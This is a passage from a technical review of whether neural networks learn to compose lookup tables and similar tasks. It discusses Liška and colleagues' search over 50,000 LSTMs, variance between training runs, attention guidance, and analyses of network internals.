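Two recent studies use less detailed targets. Both train looped transformers instead of standard recurrent networks. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly to a hidden state, and the training is similar in that each repetition has its own target.

Shapiro (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, trained a small language model on scrambled rule tables such as "Ben passes to Max. Max passes to Eve." Given a starting name and a number of steps, the model has to follow the rules for that many steps. After each loop, the program decodes the name that the hidden state represents and compares it with the correct one. The targets therefore specify which name the state should represent at each step, but not how the state should encode it.

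Shapiro then removed the intermediate targets and graded only the final answer, and the model kept computing one step per loop. Liška and colleagues could not have observed this, because they froze the LSTM before teaching the tables. Shapiro's result suggests that intermediate targets can be temporary, though the model needed them to learn the procedure and became less reliable beyond about 1.5 times the depth at which it had received them.

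Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PAR*, found that step-by-step targets alone did not keep the computation accurate over long sequences. Their models track objects as a series of moves rearranges them among five boxes. The prediction after loop k has to match the arrangement after k moves, and the program rescales the hidden state to its original size after every loop. In the main ablation, models trained on up to 16 moves remained accurate at 16 times that length. Models trained with the same targets but without the rescaling became inaccurate before 2.2 times the training length. Omlin and Giles met a related problem in their sigmoid networks, where a correct rule for the next state is not enough if the stored state drifts.

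Even with both forms of help, the outcome varied between training runs. Wang and colleagues trained three larger language models three times each and tested them at 16 times the training length. Each model's best run reached 100% accuracy, but the models' average accuracies over the three runs were 72%, 58% and 81%.

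## Fifty thousand networks trained on examples alone

In their second experiment, Liška and colleagues removed the targets for the hidden state and trained 50,000 networks on inputs and correct answers alone.

### The search

The LSTM layer had 60 units, about twice as many as the hand-designed code needs, followed by a layer of 10 sigmoid units as before. Each run began with random weights between −0.1 and 0.1. The network trained on a million episodes of atomic tasks, then on another million that mixed atomic and composed tasks. All 50,000 networks learned the same eight tables. Liška and colleagues then scored every network on the 128 withheld items, two from each pair of tables.

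This is the held-out-inputs test, the least demanding of the four ways to withhold composed tasks. Most networks mastered the atomic tasks by the end of the first phase, and the composed tasks on trained inputs by the end of the second. A low score on the withheld items therefore usually means the network generalised poorly, not that it failed to learn its training data.

The average score was 19.60%. In the random-task-codes control, where the codes of composed tasks had no consistent relation to the tables, 1,000 networks averaged 4.56%, so accidental overlaps between tables explain only a small part of the result. Liška and colleagues also list a score of 0.01% for guessing six random bits. Such a guess is right one time in 64, or about 1.6%, so their figure is probably a fraction, not a percentage, but 19.60% is far above chance either way.

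An average of 19.60% is still not far above the 12.5% expected from a network that applies the first table correctly and guesses the final string. Since Liška and colleagues counted only complete answers, the scores don't show at which step the networks went wrong.

About 2% of the runs, or 1,000 networks, did far better, scoring above 80%. About 375 networks, or 0.75%, scored above 90%, which takes at least 116 correct answers out of 128. Guessing by elimination cannot account for scores this high. At a rate of 0.75%, an experimenter needs about 92 runs for an even chance of finding a network above 90%, and about 400 runs for a 95% chance. The search used only one set of tables, so the rate might be different for another set.

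Liška and colleagues also tested randomly initialised networks without training them, and none did better than chance. Gradient descent was therefore necessary for the successes, even though it rarely produced them. The researchers then varied the set-up to find out what the successful networks had learned and why so few runs succeeded.

| Set-up | Networks | Result on withheld inputs |
|---|---|---|
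| Main search | 50,000 | average 19.60%; 0.75% of networks above 90% |
| Composed tasks with inconsistent codes | 1,000 | average 4.56% |
| Composed tasks with shuffled but consistent codes | 5,000 | same distribution as the main search |
| Composed tasks only | 7,000 | 5.55% of networks above 90% |
| Re-runs from one very good initialisation | 1,000 | similar to the re-runs from the bad one |
| Re-runs from one very bad initialisation | 1,000 | similar to the re-runs from the good one |

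### Using a code without reading it

The letters in «gc» also name tables in the atomic tasks, so a network that had learned what g and c mean could work out the composed task from its code. To test whether the networks did this, Liška and colleagues shuffled the codes of the composed tasks but kept each code's meaning fixed throughout training. For example, «gc» might always stand for "a, then f".

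The 5,000 networks trained with shuffled codes had the same distribution of scores as those in the main search. A network that relies on the letters should do worse with shuffled codes, so the letters had evidently made no measurable difference to the chance of success.

A network can answer withheld inputs even if it treats all 64 codes as arbitrary names, as long as it learns which codes share a step. Suppose training leaves out the input 001 for the pair "g, then c", with the tables g and c from the earlier example. The correct answer is 110 followed by 111. The letters don't matter here, so this pair's code can be called N17.

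Seven other codes stand for pairs that begin with table g. Their examples give the same intermediate results as N17 wherever the inputs overlap. For example, 000 becomes 010 and 010 becomes 001. The network can therefore use one stored first step for all eight codes. The examples for at least one of the other seven codes almost certainly include the input missing from N17's examples, and they show that 001 becomes 110. If the experimenter chooses the withheld strings independently for each pair, the probability that all seven lack this input is (1/4)^7, or about one in 16,000.

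The second step works in the same way. Seven other codes stand for pairs that end with table c, and whenever one of them has 110 as its intermediate result, its final result is 111. The network can combine the two steps and answer 110111, even though it has never trained on 001 under N17 and no training example of N17 has 110 as its intermediate result.

A network that does this meets Liška and colleagues' definition of composing, but it has to learn separately which two steps each of the 64 codes calls for. This is composition in a weak sense. In the strong sense, a network learns what each of the eight letters stands for and works out the meaning of any code from its letters and their order.

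The difference shows on held-out compositions, where a network that treats the code as a name has no examples to draw on and can only guess. Two worked examples would usually be enough, in principle, to identify both steps, because two different random tables agree on two given strings only one time in 56.

Liška and colleagues tried this harder test, training networks on some of the pairs and testing them on others. They report in a footnote, without figures, that the networks did not generalise well, and they conclude that the networks represent each composed code as a single unit. The shuffled-code result supports this, but neither result excludes a rare network that reads the individual letters. Fewer than one run in a hundred passes the easier test, so a small sample could miss such a network, and the footnote doesn't give the number of networks tested.

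The training data did little to favour reading each code as a combination of letters. All 64 codes appeared in training, each with six input strings, so a network could fit the data equally well by treating the codes as 64 separate names or by learning a rule for combining eight letters.

### Training without the atomic tasks

Liška and colleagues found that networks succeeded more often without training on the atomic tasks, even though that training teaches all eight tables before the network has to combine them. Of 7,000 networks trained only on composed tasks, 5.55%, or nearly 390, scored above 90%. That is about seven times the rate in the main search, and high enough for 13 runs to give a better than even chance of at least one success. Leaving out the atomic tasks also made very poor results more common, with more networks falling to the level of the random-task-codes control.

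These networks never trained on a table by itself, so the successful ones must have learned the individual steps from composed examples. Liška and colleagues think the successful networks in the main search probably did the same and made little use of what they had learned from the atomic tasks. This fits the shuffled-code result, because a network that builds its own version of each table while learning the pairs doesn't need to connect the letter g in «gc» with the letter g in an atomic task.

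It also weakens the usual description of the experiment, in which a network learns skills and then recombines them. The networks may have recombined skills that they learned from the combinations.

It is less clear why atomic training lowers the success rate, because the comparison changes two things. Without atomic tasks, the network starts composed training with small random weights instead of weights already adapted to single lookups. It is also not trained on atomic tasks alongside the composed ones. Mixing both kinds of task from the first episode would help to separate these explanations.

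### Starting weights and training order

The successful networks might have started with better weights. To check, Liška and colleagues took the starting weights of one network that had achieved a perfect score and one that had failed to generalise, and trained 1,000 new networks from each set. The order of the training examples varied between runs. The timing of the weight updates also varied, because 40 processors trained each network in parallel without waiting for one another.

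The two sets of re-runs had similar distributions of scores. Liška and colleagues conclude that the starting weights have very little effect, at least within the range they tried, and that small random factors such as the order of tasks and updates determine whether a network memorises or composes.

The experiment rules out an initialisation that reliably leads to success, but it is less informative about small advantages. At a success rate of 0.75%, 1,000 re-runs should produce seven or eight networks above 90%, so a difference between seven and twelve could easily be chance. The experiment also compared only two of the 50,000 initialisations.

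The claim that order is decisive also needs a test that fixes the order and varies only the starting weights. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, ran this kind of test on image classifiers, using separate random seeds for the starting weights, the order of the data and the alterations made to the images. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.160 percentage points over 4,000 long training runs when all three seeds varied, and 0.158 when only the starting weights did. Varying only the order or only the alterations produced similar standard deviations.

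So in long training runs, each source of randomness could produce the full spread by itself. Jordan found that multiplying a single starting weight by 1.001 made two otherwise identical networks disagree about as often as two unrelated runs. If the lookup networks behave similarly, re-running them with a fixed order and new starting weights would also give the full range of scores. The order would then be just one of the sources that can produce that range on their own.

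Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, show when this sensitivity arises. They copied a partly trained network, changed one copy slightly, and trained both on the same sequence of examples. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to make the copies reach different solutions. This sensitivity fell quickly as training went on, and it was lower in wider or shallower networks and when the learning rate rose more gradually at the start. They used image and language models and did not test whether the solutions were compositional, but their results explain how two runs from the same weights can end up far apart.

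The starting weights are even less likely to matter in Liška and colleagues' two-phase training, because a million updates on randomly ordered atomic tasks change them before the first composed task appears.

The order of the data alone also separated success from failure in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023). All runs of a given vision model started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in how the training examples were grouped into batches. In the two set-ups that generalised best, most of the five runs did well on all three test sets that differed from the training data, while one or two did much worse on all three. With five runs per set-up the rates are very uncertain, but the pattern matches the re-runs from the good initialisation.

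### How widely training runs differ

Large differences between runs are common when the test items differ from the training data. Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian (2018), in *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models*, trained 50 LSTM sequence-to-sequence models that differed only in their random seed. The models had to replace each input symbol with three output symbols from a set specific to that input symbol. Training inputs had five to ten symbols and no repeats.

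| Test inputs | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 99.73% | 99.85% | 99.88% |
| With repeated symbols | 45.70% | 86.67% | 99.85% |
| One to four symbols | 32.80% | 64.36% | 96.35% |
| Eleven to fifteen symbols | 0.15% | 32.09% | 97.60% |

An ordinary test set would not have revealed these differences. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020) reports a similar range for simple recurrent networks with attention on a grammatical task. Depending on the seed, the networks got the first word right in 17% to 90% of the sentences designed to test generalisation. The lookup networks are therefore unusual mainly in how rarely they succeed.

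Networks can differ in more than their test scores. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found that networks with identical settings solved the same task in qualitatively different ways. Some differences appeared in the networks' internal activity on familiar inputs, and others appeared only on inputs outside the range of the training data.

Recurrent networks do not always vary this much. According to *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), their bias towards simple solutions is so strong on many tasks modelled on neuroscience experiments that separate runs converge on effectively the same one. They also reuse parts of their dynamics where possible. A composer has far fewer lookup-table entries to store than a memoriser, so the low success rate suggests that simplicity for gradient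 descent is not measured by the number of entries.

Network size may also matter. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 transformers of each size on addition problems up to length 35 and tested them at length 40. At many sizes, the scores split into a high group and a low group. One-layer models never succeeded, whatever their width, although they were perfect on problems like those in training. Above a minimum size, some runs succeeded and others failed, and the share that succeeded rose gradually with size.

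In such cases the average score describes few of the individual networks. An average of 50% could mean that every network is half right or that half the networks have solved the task. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the probability of success and the quality of the successful runs separately. Liška and colleagues came close to this by reporting the share of networks that scored above 80% and 90%. However, they searched with only one size of network, so the success rate of 0.75% may reflect the choice of 60 LSTM units as much as it reflects recurrent networks in general.

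Training length is another possible limit. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed ten training runs at each of five sizes of the Pythia language models. One test was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. At the smaller sizes, some runs never learned to do this, and the rest learned it at widely different times. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

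Some of the failed lookup networks might also have succeeded with more training, but there is reason to doubt it. A network that has memorised its composed training items has little loss left to drive further learning, whereas the language models were still learning from new text. The mechanism may also differ, because Baherwani and colleagues traced the language models' sudden improvements to attention patterns, and the networks in the lookup search have no attention. Copying the later patterns into an earlier version of the same language model recovered most of the missing ability.

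### Selecting the successful networks

Liška and colleagues suggest building on the rare successes by training a population of networks with gradient descent and using an evolutionary procedure to keep and vary the ones that generalise best. They argue that gradient descent alone is poorly suited to selecting for generalisation, because success on new problems is hard to express as a differentiable loss.

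Such a procedure would no longer learn from the training examples alone. Selecting a network for its success on withheld items requires the correct answers to those items, so selection is a form of supervision. It provides much less information than training on the answers would. Choosing a network from the best 0.75% conveys about seven bits, while the 128 answers contain 768 bits. But the information adds up over many generations. The items used for selection also stop being a fair test, so the experimenter needs another set that was not used for training or selection.

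The chosen networks should do well on that further set if their high scores reflect real differences between runs rather than luck. Jordan found that image classifiers which scored unusually well on one half of an ordinary test set did almost no better than average on the other half, so their advantage was luck. The differences between runs were real, however, on images of a different kind from the training data. A lookup network that scores more than 90% on 128 items is too far above the average for luck to explain, so it should also do well on other withheld inputs for the trained pairs.

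A network that does well on one test need not do well on another. In the experiment of Weber and colleagues, the network with the best score on long inputs, 97.60%, had the worst score on inputs with repeated symbols, 45.70%. Across all 50 runs, scores on the two tests had a correlation of −0.71. Selecting lookup networks for withheld inputs could similarly produce a population that composes very well in the weak sense and still can't read a new code. Liška and colleagues seem to have anticipated this, since they propose to select on held-out compositions. But they report poor results on that test in a footnote, and selection requires some networks to do better than others.

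Evolution also requires that offspring inherit whatever made their parents successful. Starting weights are a poor choice for this, because in the re-runs, 1,000 networks given a successful parent's starting weights did no better than 1,000 given an unsuccessful one's. Offspring could instead inherit the trained weights, which would preserve the parent's solution for the existing tables, but it is an open question whether this would make them better at learning new ones. They might also inherit a different architecture or training procedure, and Liška and colleagues mention networks that grow during training.

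They informally tried NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm that changes a network's weights and wiring and adds units and connections over time. It failed to solve even the atomic tasks. Because NEAT doesn't use gradient descent, this failure is little evidence against the combination they proposed, but it shows that evolutionary algorithms can fail at plain memorisation.

Evolution has worked better on tasks that follow a rule. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) evolved recurrent networks with mutations based on NEAT. They favoured networks that needed the fewest total bits to describe both the network and the training data given its predictions. This criterion needs no withheld answers. It penalises large networks that memorise the data, because the network takes many bits to describe, and tiny networks that predict badly, because the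 data does.

The evolved networks learned several artificial languages, including one whose strings are a number of a's followed by the same number of b's. For some of these languages, Lan and colleagues proved that the network is correct on strings of any length. The search took a lot of computation, with a single run evolving 125,000 networks over 25,000 generations, or about three billion candidates.

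Lan and colleagues did not try lookup tables, but a criterion of this kind should favour composition there. One random table takes about 15 bits to specify, so eight take 122 bits. Storing the 64 composed tables as well brings the total to about 1,100 bits. A composing network also needs machinery for chaining tables, but its description is still shorter than a memorising network's unless that machinery takes nearly 1,000 bits. Finding such a network by mutation would be difficult, given how NEAT fared on the atomic tasks.

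Later work also shows that gradient descent can optimise for generalisation. Lake (2019), in *Compositional generalization through meta sequence-to-sequence learning*, trained a recurrent network on a long series of small problems in which words changed their meanings from one problem to the next. In each problem, the network received a few solved examples and then had to answer new queries. The loss was computed on those queries, so every update rewarded correct answers to items outside the solved examples.

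In one experiment, each problem paired four made-up words with four colours but gave only three of the pairings. The network had to infer the fourth by elimination, which ordinary networks failed to do in Gandhi and Lake's tests. After this training, it was 100% correct on new pairings in all five training runs, so the result no longer depended on finding a lucky run. Lake's network is not a standard recurrent network, because it has an external memory for the solved examples. Its training uses correct answers to the queries, as evolutionary selection would, but gets far more information from each answer.

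Marco Baroni, who ran the lookup search with two colleagues, later used this approach instead of evolution. He and Lake trained their 2023 transformer on a similar stream of changing problems. They still used some selection, since their main analysis uses the most systematic of ten training runs, chosen by how much probability it gave to the correct answers.

It may also be possible to pick out good networks without any withheld answers. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 transformers to classify strings of brackets. Every training string fitted two rules equally well, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and the other requiring correct nesting. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but they differed in which rule they followed on new ones. Models whose attention tracked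 the nesting on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on strings where the two rules disagreed.

The attention pattern was a useful sign even where it did not produce the behaviour. When Li and colleagues disabled attention components that tracked nesting, they found that some had worked against the nesting rule. For lookup networks, a comparable sign might be a common component in the hidden state after every code that begins with the same table. An experimenter could check for this using the training items alone, but would first have to show, on a separate group of networks, that it predicts success on withheld items.

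## Supervising attention and what it changes inside the network

Liška and colleagues' networks rarely learned to compose when trained on answers alone, but they did when given targets for every unit of the hidden state. Hupkes and colleagues gave much less help. While training a sequence-to-sequence model with attention, they specified which input symbol the model should attend to for each output symbol. They call this attentive guidance and compare it to teaching a child to read by pointing at the letters.

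### The attention target

Attentive guidance adds one term to the loss:

L_AG = L + Σ_{t=1}^{T} Σ_{i=1}^{N} −a_{i,t} log â_{i,t}

L is the ordinary cross-entropy on the output symbols, T is the length of the output and N is the length of the input. â_{i,t} is the model's attention weight on input position i at output step t, and a_{i,t} is the target weight. At each step the target is 1 for the correct position and 0 for all the others, so the inner sum reduces to the negative logarithm of the model's weight on the correct position. The sum is zero when all the attention is on that position, and it grows without limit as the weight there approaches zero.

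For the input 001 t2 t1, where t2 turns 001 into 010 and t1 turns 010 into 111, the correct output is 001 010 111. With input positions numbered from 0, the attention target is 0 1 2. The model's weights in this table are invented for illustration.

| Correct output | Symbol to attend to | Target weights | Model's weights | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 001 (position 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.69 |
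| 010 | t2 (position 1) | 0, 1, 0 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.92 |
| 111 | t1 (position 2) | 0, 0, 1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.36 |

The added loss for this example is 1.97, and gradient descent reduces it together with the loss on the answer. After training, the model computes its own attention without a target. Guided and unguided models therefore have the same architecture and differ only in how they were trained.

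In the lookup task, the attention target is the same for every input. It moves one symbol to the right at each step and contains no information about what any table does. Korrel's thesis, *From Sequence to Attention*, mentions that guiding attention on only a small part of the training set greatly improved performance, which makes sense if there is only one pattern to learn.

Guidance does not prevent memorisation. The encoder processes 001 and t2 before t1, so the hidden state that attention uses at t1 depends on all three inputs. A model could therefore attend to all the right positions and still treat "001 t2 t1" as one unanalysed item.

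### Scores with and without guidance

Hupkes and colleagues compared guided models with baselines whose attention was unsupervised. GRUs did better than LSTMs in early trials, so the main hyperparameter search used GRUs. It covered hidden states of 32 to 512 units, four embedding sizes, two ways of scoring attention, and two places to feed the attended information into the decoder. They trained each configuration three times.

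All baseline configurations learned the training data almost perfectly, but none scored above 30% across the held-out data. A larger hidden state helped the baselines only slightly. The guided models needed a fairly large hidden state to generalise well, but even the smallest did better than the larger baselines.

During training, the baselines continued to fit the training items, but their loss on held-out items eventually rose, which is the usual sign of overfitting. The guided models' held-out loss kept falling long after their training loss had levelled off.

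Hupkes and colleagues then trained the best configuration of each kind twice on each of four new data sets. The eight guided models were perfect or nearly perfect on held-out inputs and did well on held-out compositions. They scored slightly lower on held-out tables and new compositions, where some runs fell short of a perfect score. The baselines did poorly on all four tests. Hupkes and colleagues used the held-out tables to decide when to stop training, so that test was not fully independent. This is unlikely to explain the difference, because the guided models did not overfit and so did not need early stopping.

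Baan and colleagues repeated the comparison with five models of each kind and listed the score of every run, in per cent:

| Test | Guided runs | Average | Unguided runs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out inputs | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100 | 20, 20, 23, 23, 20 | 21 |
| Held-out compositions | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100 | 25, 16, 25, 22, 23 | 22 |
| Held-out tables | 85, 98, 88, 98, 94 | 93 | 4, 6, 4, 3, 7 | 5 |
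| New compositions | 69, 97, 81, 97, 91 | 87 | 0, 0, 3, 3, 6 | 2 |

The guided models' remaining errors seem to come from individual unfamiliar tables rather than from new pairings. The models made no errors when both tables had appeared in other chains. In each run, the error rate on new compositions, which contain two unfamiliar tables, was about one and a half to two times the rate on held-out tables, which contain one. In the worst run, the rates were 31% and 15%. This is roughly the pattern to expect if each unfamiliar table had its own chance of causing an error when it first appeared in a chain.

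The unguided models did as well on pairs they had never seen as on pairs they had practised with six other strings. A network that stored each pair under a single name would do much worse on an unseen pair, as Liška and colleagues' networks apparently did. The models here read the string first and then each table name as a separate symbol, which may have led them to process the names partly separately. Their scores were still not far above the 12.5% expected from getting the first step right and guessing the second.

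Korrel and colleagues later improved the unguided baseline somewhat in a search that included dropout, which switches off random units during training. The unguided model scored 38% on held-out inputs, 43% on held-out compositions and 8% on held-out tables, still far below the guided models.

Guided attention concentrates on one position at a time, so the concentration itself might have produced the improvement. Hupkes and colleagues tested this with Gumbel-softmax, a method that adds random noise to the attention scores and pushes nearly all the weight onto a single position while still allowing training by gradient descent. The model was free to choose any position, and its performance did not improve comparably. When Korrel and colleagues made the same change to their own baseline, it scored 34% on held-out inputs, 39% on held-out compositions and 8% on held-out tables, no better than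 before. Concentrated attention is therefore not enough, because the model must also learn which symbol to attend to.

### Supplying the correct attention

The guided models had trained on chains of at most two tables. When Hupkes and colleagues gave them longer chains, their attention became more diffuse and their accuracy fell rapidly. In one example from Korrel's thesis, misdirected attention on a chain of three tables made the model end its answer too early. Training on chains of up to five tables did not solve the problem.

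The failure could have been in applying the tables or in directing the attention. To separate the two, Hupkes and colleagues replaced the computed attention pattern with the correct one during both training and testing, a set-up they call oracle guidance. These models were almost always perfect, even on very long chains.

Korrel's thesis reports a more direct test. A model trained with ordinary guidance kept the same weights but received the correct attention only during testing. It then generalised to longer chains about as well as a model trained with the correct attention throughout. The first model had therefore already learned to apply one table after another, but had difficulty moving its attention along the input.

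When the experimenter supplies the correct attention, the decoder only has to do a single lookup at each step. The experimenter is then deciding which function to use next, as the controller does in a modular network.

That decision follows a very simple rule in this task, so the models' failure to extend it is surprising. One plausible reason is that the attention mechanism has no built-in way of finding "the next position". It compares the decoder's state with each encoder state, so both must encode some form of count for the right pair to match. Training on short chains doesn't cover higher counts. Training on chains of five would extend the range of counts covered without supplying a general rule for counting.

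Hupkes and colleagues suggest that one model could learn the answers and another the attention. The thesis notes that this may leave most of the problem unsolved, because producing the right attention could be as hard as solving the original task. Its results on Lake and Baroni's navigation commands illustrate this. On commands with longer outputs than any in training, the baseline averaged 8%, the guided model 13%, and the model with supplied attention 100%.

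Correct attention was not enough on every test, however. When the training data contained the command "jump" only by itself, models with supplied attention averaged 0.06% on commands that combined it with other words. The thesis questions whether this is a fair test, because the training data gave no evidence that "jump" should behave like "walk" or "run". The result does at least show that attending to a word does not help if the model has not learned how to use that word in combination.

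### Symbol rewriting and database queries

Hupkes and colleagues also tested guidance on the symbol rewriting task of Weber and colleagues, in which a model replaces each input symbol with three outputs from that symbol's own set.

In a simplified version with two input symbols, A can be rewritten with a1, a2 and a3 in any order, and each of these comes in two variants, so there are 3! × 2³ = 48 valid ways to rewrite A. For the input "A B", one valid output has three a's followed by three b's, so the attention target is 0 0 0 1 1 1. The training data contains randomly chosen valid outputs, which makes it hard to succeed by memorising. In testing, any valid output counts as correct. The task involves no chaining, since the result for A has no effect on B.

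Hupkes and colleagues trained 50 guided models and 50 unguided ones. The guided models were more accurate, learned faster and varied much less between runs, but they did not fully solve the task. Korrel's thesis reports that the guided models were almost perfect on new inputs of familiar length. On shorter and longer inputs, they were more consistent than the baselines, but their average score was only slightly higher. When they were given the correct attention, their scores were again almost always perfect.

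The training inputs had 5 to 10 symbols and no repeats, but the validation data used to choose among models included repeated symbols and inputs of 3 to 12 symbols. The models did not train on the validation items, but they were chosen partly on the same kinds of input that the tests used. Even with this advantage, guidance alone did not overcome the difficulty with unfamiliar lengths.

Lookup tables and symbol rewriting both have an obvious correct alignment between input and output. Hupkes and colleagues acknowledge that most real data does not come with one, and call this a strong limitation. Annotating alignments by hand is slow and expensive, and a single input position may not be the right target for attention when an output depends on several words.

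Oren, Herzig and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, generated the targets automatically. Their models, LSTMs with attention, translated English questions into database queries or similar programs. A standard word-alignment program compared the questions and queries in the training set and estimated which words corresponded to which parts of a query. For example, it might link "largest" to the operation that finds a maximum. If the program linked the next part of the query to a set I of question words, the loss gained the term

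−log Σ_{i∈I} p_i

where p_i is the attention on word i. This term is small if the attention falls anywhere within the set, so the model does not have to choose a single word. When the set contains only one word, it is the same as the term that Hupkes and colleagues used.

Oren and colleagues compared the models' accuracy on query structures absent from training with their accuracy on familiar ones. On the four data sets of database queries, a baseline lost 84.6% of its accuracy when the structures were new, and the best combination of changes reduced the loss to 62.2%. On a fifth data set, of questions about text passages, the loss fell from 96.4% to 77.1%. Attention supervision was one of several changes that helped, along with word representations from larger pretrained models, so it accounts for only part of the improvement.

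### Comparing the networks from the inside

Baan and colleagues could compare guided and unguided lookup networks part by part because both had the same architecture, with 512 GRU units in the encoder and 512 in the decoder.

They first trained a linear classifier to identify, from the encoder's hidden state, which table name the encoder had just read. To find a small group of units that was enough for this, they added units in order of their weight in the classifier until it reached 95% of its full accuracy. This took an average of 35 units in the unguided networks and 2 in the guided ones. Two units can distinguish eight tables because their values are continuous, so each table can have its own region in a plane. Identifying the current step in the input took 40 units without guidance and 2 with it.

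The unguided networks also encoded the identity of the table, but spread it over more units than the guided networks did. With all 512 units available, the classifier identified the table correctly 98% of the time in the unguided networks and 100% in the guided ones. Baan and colleagues had expected the information to be missing because they assumed an unguided network would memorise whole combinations.

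The difference was larger in the decoder, where the classifier could identify the current table from gate activity every time in the guided networks but only about half the time in the unguided ones. Always giving the most common answer would have been right 12.5% of the time. The difference is partly a direct result of the training, because guidance makes the attention mechanism deliver information about each table at the step where the decoder needs it. But it also suggests that in the unguided networks, the encoder registers each table name and the decoder fails to use the right one at the right moment.

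In the unguided networks, most update gates stayed nearly closed, so new information rarely changed the hidden state. The guided networks' gates were more selective, and some in the decoder often opened fully. Baan and colleagues suggest that these gates let in the input needed for the current step.

#### Exchanging parts

Baan and colleagues also put a component from an unguided network into a guided one, fixed its weights, and retrained the rest with guidance. If the network could not recover, the component was presumably important for composition. The scores are for new compositions, averaged over three models.

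| Unguided part placed in a guided network | Score after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Encoder's symbol vectors | 75% |
| Encoder's input weights | 89% |
| Encoder's recurrent weights | 79% |
| Whole encoder | 17% |
| Decoder's symbol vectors | 31% |
| Decoder's input weights | 60% |
| Decoder's recurrent weights | 91% |
| Whole decoder | 12% |

A guided network could recover when most individual parts of its encoder were swapped, but not when the whole encoder was replaced. In the decoder, the parts that process incoming information mattered most. The symbol vectors encode the decoder's previous output, which is the string the next table must change. The input weights receive these vectors and, in the best design of Hupkes and colleagues, also the attended information about the table. It makes sense that composition would depend on where the network combines the string with the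 table.

The scores of 89% and 91% are higher than the original 82%, but the difference may be due to chance, because the test has only 32 items and the intact networks' scores had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. Baan and colleagues suggest that the fixed parts may have acted as a useful constraint.

In the reverse exchange, Baan and colleagues put a guided encoder or decoder into an unguided network and retrained the rest on answers alone. The network scored 2%, compared with 1% before. Half of a working solution was not enough for gradient descent to find the other half without guidance.

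#### Keeping 5% of the units

In the last experiment, Baan and colleagues kept only the 5% of units with the strongest weights in the encoder and decoder of each guided network, or 26 units in each. The score on new compositions fell to 12.4%. After 20 more passes through the training data, it rose to 92.5%, above the 82.3% of the full networks.

The drop shows that the discarded units contributed to performance, but the recovery shows that the remaining 26 could compensate for their loss. It is less clear whether the smaller networks were better than the full ones, because Baan and colleagues do not report giving the full networks the same extra training, so some of the ten-point gain may come from the additional epochs.

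The pruned model's 26 units are also close to the 29 in Liška and colleagues' hand-designed solution, but the two counts are not directly comparable. The pruned model has 26 units in each of its two halves, and attention gives its decoder access to the input, so the decoder does not have to store the pending tables.

In the search by Hupkes and colleagues, guided networks that started with few units did not generalise as well. Baan and colleagues therefore ask why small networks cannot learn a solution that they can evidently represent. One possibility is that a large network gives gradient descent more ways to reach the solution, even if most of its units are unnecessary once it has been learned. This would also fit the strong effect of network size that Zhao and colleagues found in transformers.

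### How much did the guidance supply?

Hupkes and colleagues conclude that, given the right loss, sequence-to-sequence models can find compositional solutions by gradient descent without an added component for composition. Baan and colleagues conclude that large changes to the architecture are not necessarily required. The evidence supports both conclusions for chains of two tables, where the same architecture scored 21% on held-out inputs without guidance and 100% with it.

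One objection to guidance is that it gives away the decomposition. To compose tables, a network has to discover that "t2 t1" consists of two operations, that it should carry them out in order, and that each applies to the previous result. The attention target directly specifies the first two. The task format also helps, since each table has its own symbol and the model must write out the result of every step. These experiments therefore give little reason to think that a network can discover the structure of a task from examples.

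The objection does not make the result trivial. The unguided models had the same symbols and the same intermediate outputs, and they still failed. The attention target also doesn't specify how to use a table learned only as an atomic task, yet the guided models averaged 93% when a chain contained one such table and 87% when it contained two. With the reading order supplied, gradient descent found a procedure that also worked for tables that had never appeared in a chain during training.

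The experiments therefore show what gradient descent can do with modest help, less than Liška and colleagues' state targets provide but more than their unaided search had. They also locate the difficulty more precisely. Hupkes and colleagues think unguided models have trouble telling relevant patterns from accidental ones. The result of exchanging parts fits this explanation, since networks retrained on answers alone could not build on a working encoder or decoder, even though suitable weights for the rest existed.

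The claim about architecture is weaker for longer chains. Guided models with the same architecture and kind of training failed on them, and Hupkes and colleagues question whether that architecture is the best one for learning attention patterns. Korrel and colleagues later addressed this with seq2attn, a new model that learns where to attend without annotated targets.

Two further controls would help measure how much the guidance contributes. One would train the attention on a consistent but unhelpful pattern, such as always attending to the first symbol. If this also improved generalisation, the benefit would come from the regular pattern rather than the correct decomposition. The other would remove the attention target partway through training. Shapiro found that a looped transformer kept its step-by-step procedure after the intermediate targets were removed. A similar result here would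 show that guidance is needed to find the solution but not to maintain it.

### Compositional representations without compositional behaviour

The unguided networks in Baan and colleagues' study represented each table name but still could not compose. McCoy and colleagues discuss a broader version of this puzzle. They found symbol-like structure in many kinds of neural network, including GRUs, although much earlier work had found that such networks generalise poorly to new combinations.

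The formula that they substitute for a network's internal vector is called a tensor product representation. It treats a list as a set of items, or fillers, each paired with a position, or role. If f_i is the vector for an item and r_i the vector for its role, the code for the whole list is

E = W(Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i) + b

The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other and arranges the results in a matrix. W and b then turn the sum of these matrices into a vector of the right size. For example, suppose the vectors for A and B are (1, 2) and (3, 1), and the vectors for the first and second positions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The list "A B" becomes a matrix with (1, 2) in its first column and (3, 1) in its second, while "B A" has the columns swapped. Adding just the vectors for A and B would give (4, 3) for both lists.

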